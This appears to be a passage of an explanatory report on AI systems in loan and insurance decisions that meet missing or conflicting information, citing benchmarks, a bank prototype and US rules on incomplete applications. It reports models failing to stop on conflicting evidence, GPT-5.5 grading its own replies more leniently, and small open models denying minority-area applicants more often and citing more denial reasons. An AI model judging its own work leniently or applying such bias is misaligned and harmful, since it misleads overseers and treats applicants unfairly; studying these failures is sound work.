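When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, its rate was 14%, so an insurer shouldn't let a model grade itself. The true rates could be higher than those in the table, because the stricter of two independent clinicians approved only 52% of a sample of replies, while the AI judges approved 66% to 84%. However, Afrasyab audited 33 shortened prompts and found that 14 still contained a question a model could answer.

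A model that acts can do more damage than one that only talks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical office tasks, one of which the model should complete and one of which it should decline or query. Guessing at random would get at most 25% of pairs right. The table shows five of the models on two kinds of problem that also arise in loan files:

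| Model | Pairs right, missing detail | Pairs right, conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 30% |

Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem, so a lender shouldn't count on such a model to stop when the tax return shows €38,000 and the bank deposits total €29,000. Comparing the two figures in ordinary code would be safer. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at stopping when they should, so a newer model's higher score on ordinary benchmarks doesn't show that it has overcome the problem.

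Information can also go out of date while a model works. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) had models approve simulated insurance claims, and changed the policy's reimbursement limit after the model had read it. Claude Opus 5 checked the limit again unprompted and got all 10 claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right, but 9 of 10 when the approval page displayed the current policy. In a clinic-booking task, Opus 5 missed the change in all 16 cases. Reminding it to check the source raised its score to only 2 of 16, but displaying the new value raised it to 15. The samples are small, but displaying the current value is easy and would probably help a human claims handler too.

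Language models can help find gaps in a case file when the developer gives them a way to report one. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste Bank in which Claude Opus 4.8 checks corporate loan files against 36 lending rules. For each check, it can return a compliance verdict, "missing information" or "manual review required". In 396 checks on 11 real applications, it returned "missing information" 25 times and "manual review required" twice. By contrast, the simplest design in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) uses a single language model to read an insurance application and make the decision, with no completeness check and no set way to handle missing context.

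Most of Erste Bank's 25 gaps arose because the file referred to other documents that the software couldn't open, so the bank may already have had the missing information. A lender that automatically wrote to customers about each gap would annoy them by asking for papers they had already sent.

### Choosing what to do with the case

Once the system has found a gap, the best response depends on whether anyone can fill it and whether doing so could matter:

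| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The decision would be the same whatever the missing fact is | Approve or deny now |
| A document the customer can get might change the decision | Ask for that document by name |
| The sources conflict, or the relevant fact has no field | Refer the case to a person |
| Nothing more can be learned | Decide on the available evidence and give the real reasons |

A single "unclear" category, like the yellow light in German banks, combines the second and third rows. This is simpler, but analysts then spend time on cases that a short message to the customer could have settled.

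Whether the reviewer should see a provisional score is harder to decide. Bondi and colleagues' results favor hiding it, because a model's guess is least reliable on the cases it refers. But a loan officer who has learned something new needs to know how far the applicant is from the threshold, and a yes-or-no signal wouldn't show her that either. The bank could have her record her own view before seeing the score. It could also show a range, such as "6% now, 1% or 26% with a bank statement", to make clear that the 6% is provisional. Neither experiment tested these options, so a bank should try them on a few officers first.

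The referral note can be more specific than "insufficient data". For the thin-file applicant, it might read: "We have no bank statements for March to May, and they are not in our own records. The income figure comes from the application form and nobody has verified it. Regular deposits above €2,400 would lead to approval." This covers what is missing, where the bank has already looked and what would change the outcome. The last sentence of the note is a counterfactual, so the software has to test it on the model first. The bank may want to leave the €2,400 out of the customer's version, since it could tempt some people to move money between accounts.

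For claims, Jabbour and colleagues' findings suggest adding a line such as "The system has not assessed the second fall. This is not evidence against the claim." The clinicians in their study had confirmed a similar statement only once, before they started. Repeating the line next to each blank might work better, though nobody has shown that it does.

### Workload and deadlines

Referrals are worthwhile only if someone has time to review them. Suppose a loan officer needs 12 minutes per file and has eight hours, enough for 40 files. If the system refers 100 a day, she can skim them all in under five minutes each or leave 60 waiting. Either way, each extra referral takes time from another applicant, so a review costs more than the €200 in her pay. If it costs €300, the range for referral under Chow's rule narrows from 4–60% to 6–40%. Narrowing the range openly is better than keeping it wide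 and letting officers rush.

The bank should also decide which files to review first. A file in which one phone call is likely to change the decision should come before one that will look the same after an hour's work. Starting with the files closest to a threshold may be a bad choice, for the reason shown in the earlier example.

Waiting can itself harm a claimant. If a patient's approved stay ends tomorrow, a letter that arrives next week will be too late. The insurer's doctor could phone the clinic, or approve two more days while the letter is on its way. A system also needs a rule for what happens when the time runs out. If the rule is to deny the claim, a lost email will lead to a denial that nobody decided on.

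### US rules on missing information

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a US lender 30 days to respond to an incomplete application if the applicant could supply what is missing. The lender can deny the application or send a written notice of incompleteness. The notice must specify the information the lender needs, set a reasonable deadline and warn that the lender will not consider the application further if the applicant misses the deadline. If the applicant replies in time, the lender has to decide and notify her as usual; otherwise, it has no further obligation to her.

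Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender may give "incomplete application" as its reason for a denial only if it has too little data to decide. If it has enough data despite a gap and denies the application on its merits, it must give the actual reasons. The procedure for incomplete applications also doesn't suit someone with no credit history to send, such as a nurse who moved to the country last year. Her application isn't incomplete in this sense, so a lender that turns her down must state a reason such as limited credit experience.

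For health plans from private employers, federal rules under ERISA set deadlines that depend on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Usual deadline | If the patient must supply more information |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care | 72 hours | The plan says what it needs within 24 hours, gives the patient at least 48 hours, then decides within 48 hours |
| Care not yet given | 15 days | The plan can extend once by up to 15 days and gives the patient at least 45 days to reply |
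| Care already given | 30 days | The plan can extend once by up to 15 days and gives the patient at least 45 days to reply |

In the last two rows, the time limit is paused from the day the plan sends the notice until the patient responds. The notice must describe the information needed. If the plan denies the claim, it must also tell the patient what further material would complete the claim and why it is needed, which comes close to requiring a counterfactual explanation. If a patient already in urgent treatment asks to extend it at least 24 hours before the approved care ends, the plan has only 24 hours to decide.

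Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had seven days to decide a standard prior authorization request. They have 72 hours for an urgent one. They can take up to 14 more days in limited circumstances, for example if they need medical evidence from an out-of-network provider and that evidence may change a decision to deny. As in the bank statement example, the delay is justified only if the evidence could change the outcome.

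State rules cover most car and home claims. In California, an insurer normally has 40 days to accept or deny a claim after receiving proof of it. If it needs longer, it must explain why and list any further information it needs, then write again every 30 days until it decides.

### When "insufficient information" means no

A request for documents can have the same effect as a denial. The applicant may not understand the letter, may be unable to get the document, or may give up. She then gets no loan, and the lender never has to explain what was wrong with her application.

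Cases with too little data can also be missing from denial rates. US mortgage data counts applications closed as incomplete separately from denials. Suppose a lender denies 100 of 1,000 applicants in each of two neighborhoods. It asks another 50 people in the first and 200 in the second for more documents. In each group, 40% never reply, and the lender closes their applications as incomplete. If it approves everyone else, the denial rate is 10% in both neighborhoods, but 12% of applicants in the first and 18% in the second end up without a loan.

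In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) show how a gap in the data can combine with bias when a system cannot request more information. They gave four small open language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-Open-Finance-8B) real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. Each application appeared twice, once with its actual neighborhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with a mostly White neighborhood of similar relative income. The prompt contained no credit history or employment record, yet the models could only approve or deny. For each denial, they had to choose from nine standard reasons, including "unverifiable information" and "incomplete application".

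Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often, with the largest gap being 54.7% versus 34.0%. When a model denied both versions, it usually listed more reasons for the minority-area one, although the applicant's finances were identical. Mistral-7B did this even though its denial rates were almost equal, so checking denial rates alone would have missed it. Instructing the models to be fair did not reliably help, and tended to widen the gap in the use of "other", the reason that is hardest to contest. Lenders would probably use stronger models, but they can run the same test on any model.

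A lender can find out whether its requests for more information act as denials by tracking how many people reply, how long they take and how many get the loan, and comparing these figures between groups. If 95 of 100 people who send a bank statement get the same decision they would have got without it, the lender is probably asking too many people. These counts don't show whether the people who never replied would have repaid a loan. To find out, the lender could waive the request for a small random sample of applicants near the threshold, decide using the data it already has and track whether the loans it approves are repaid.
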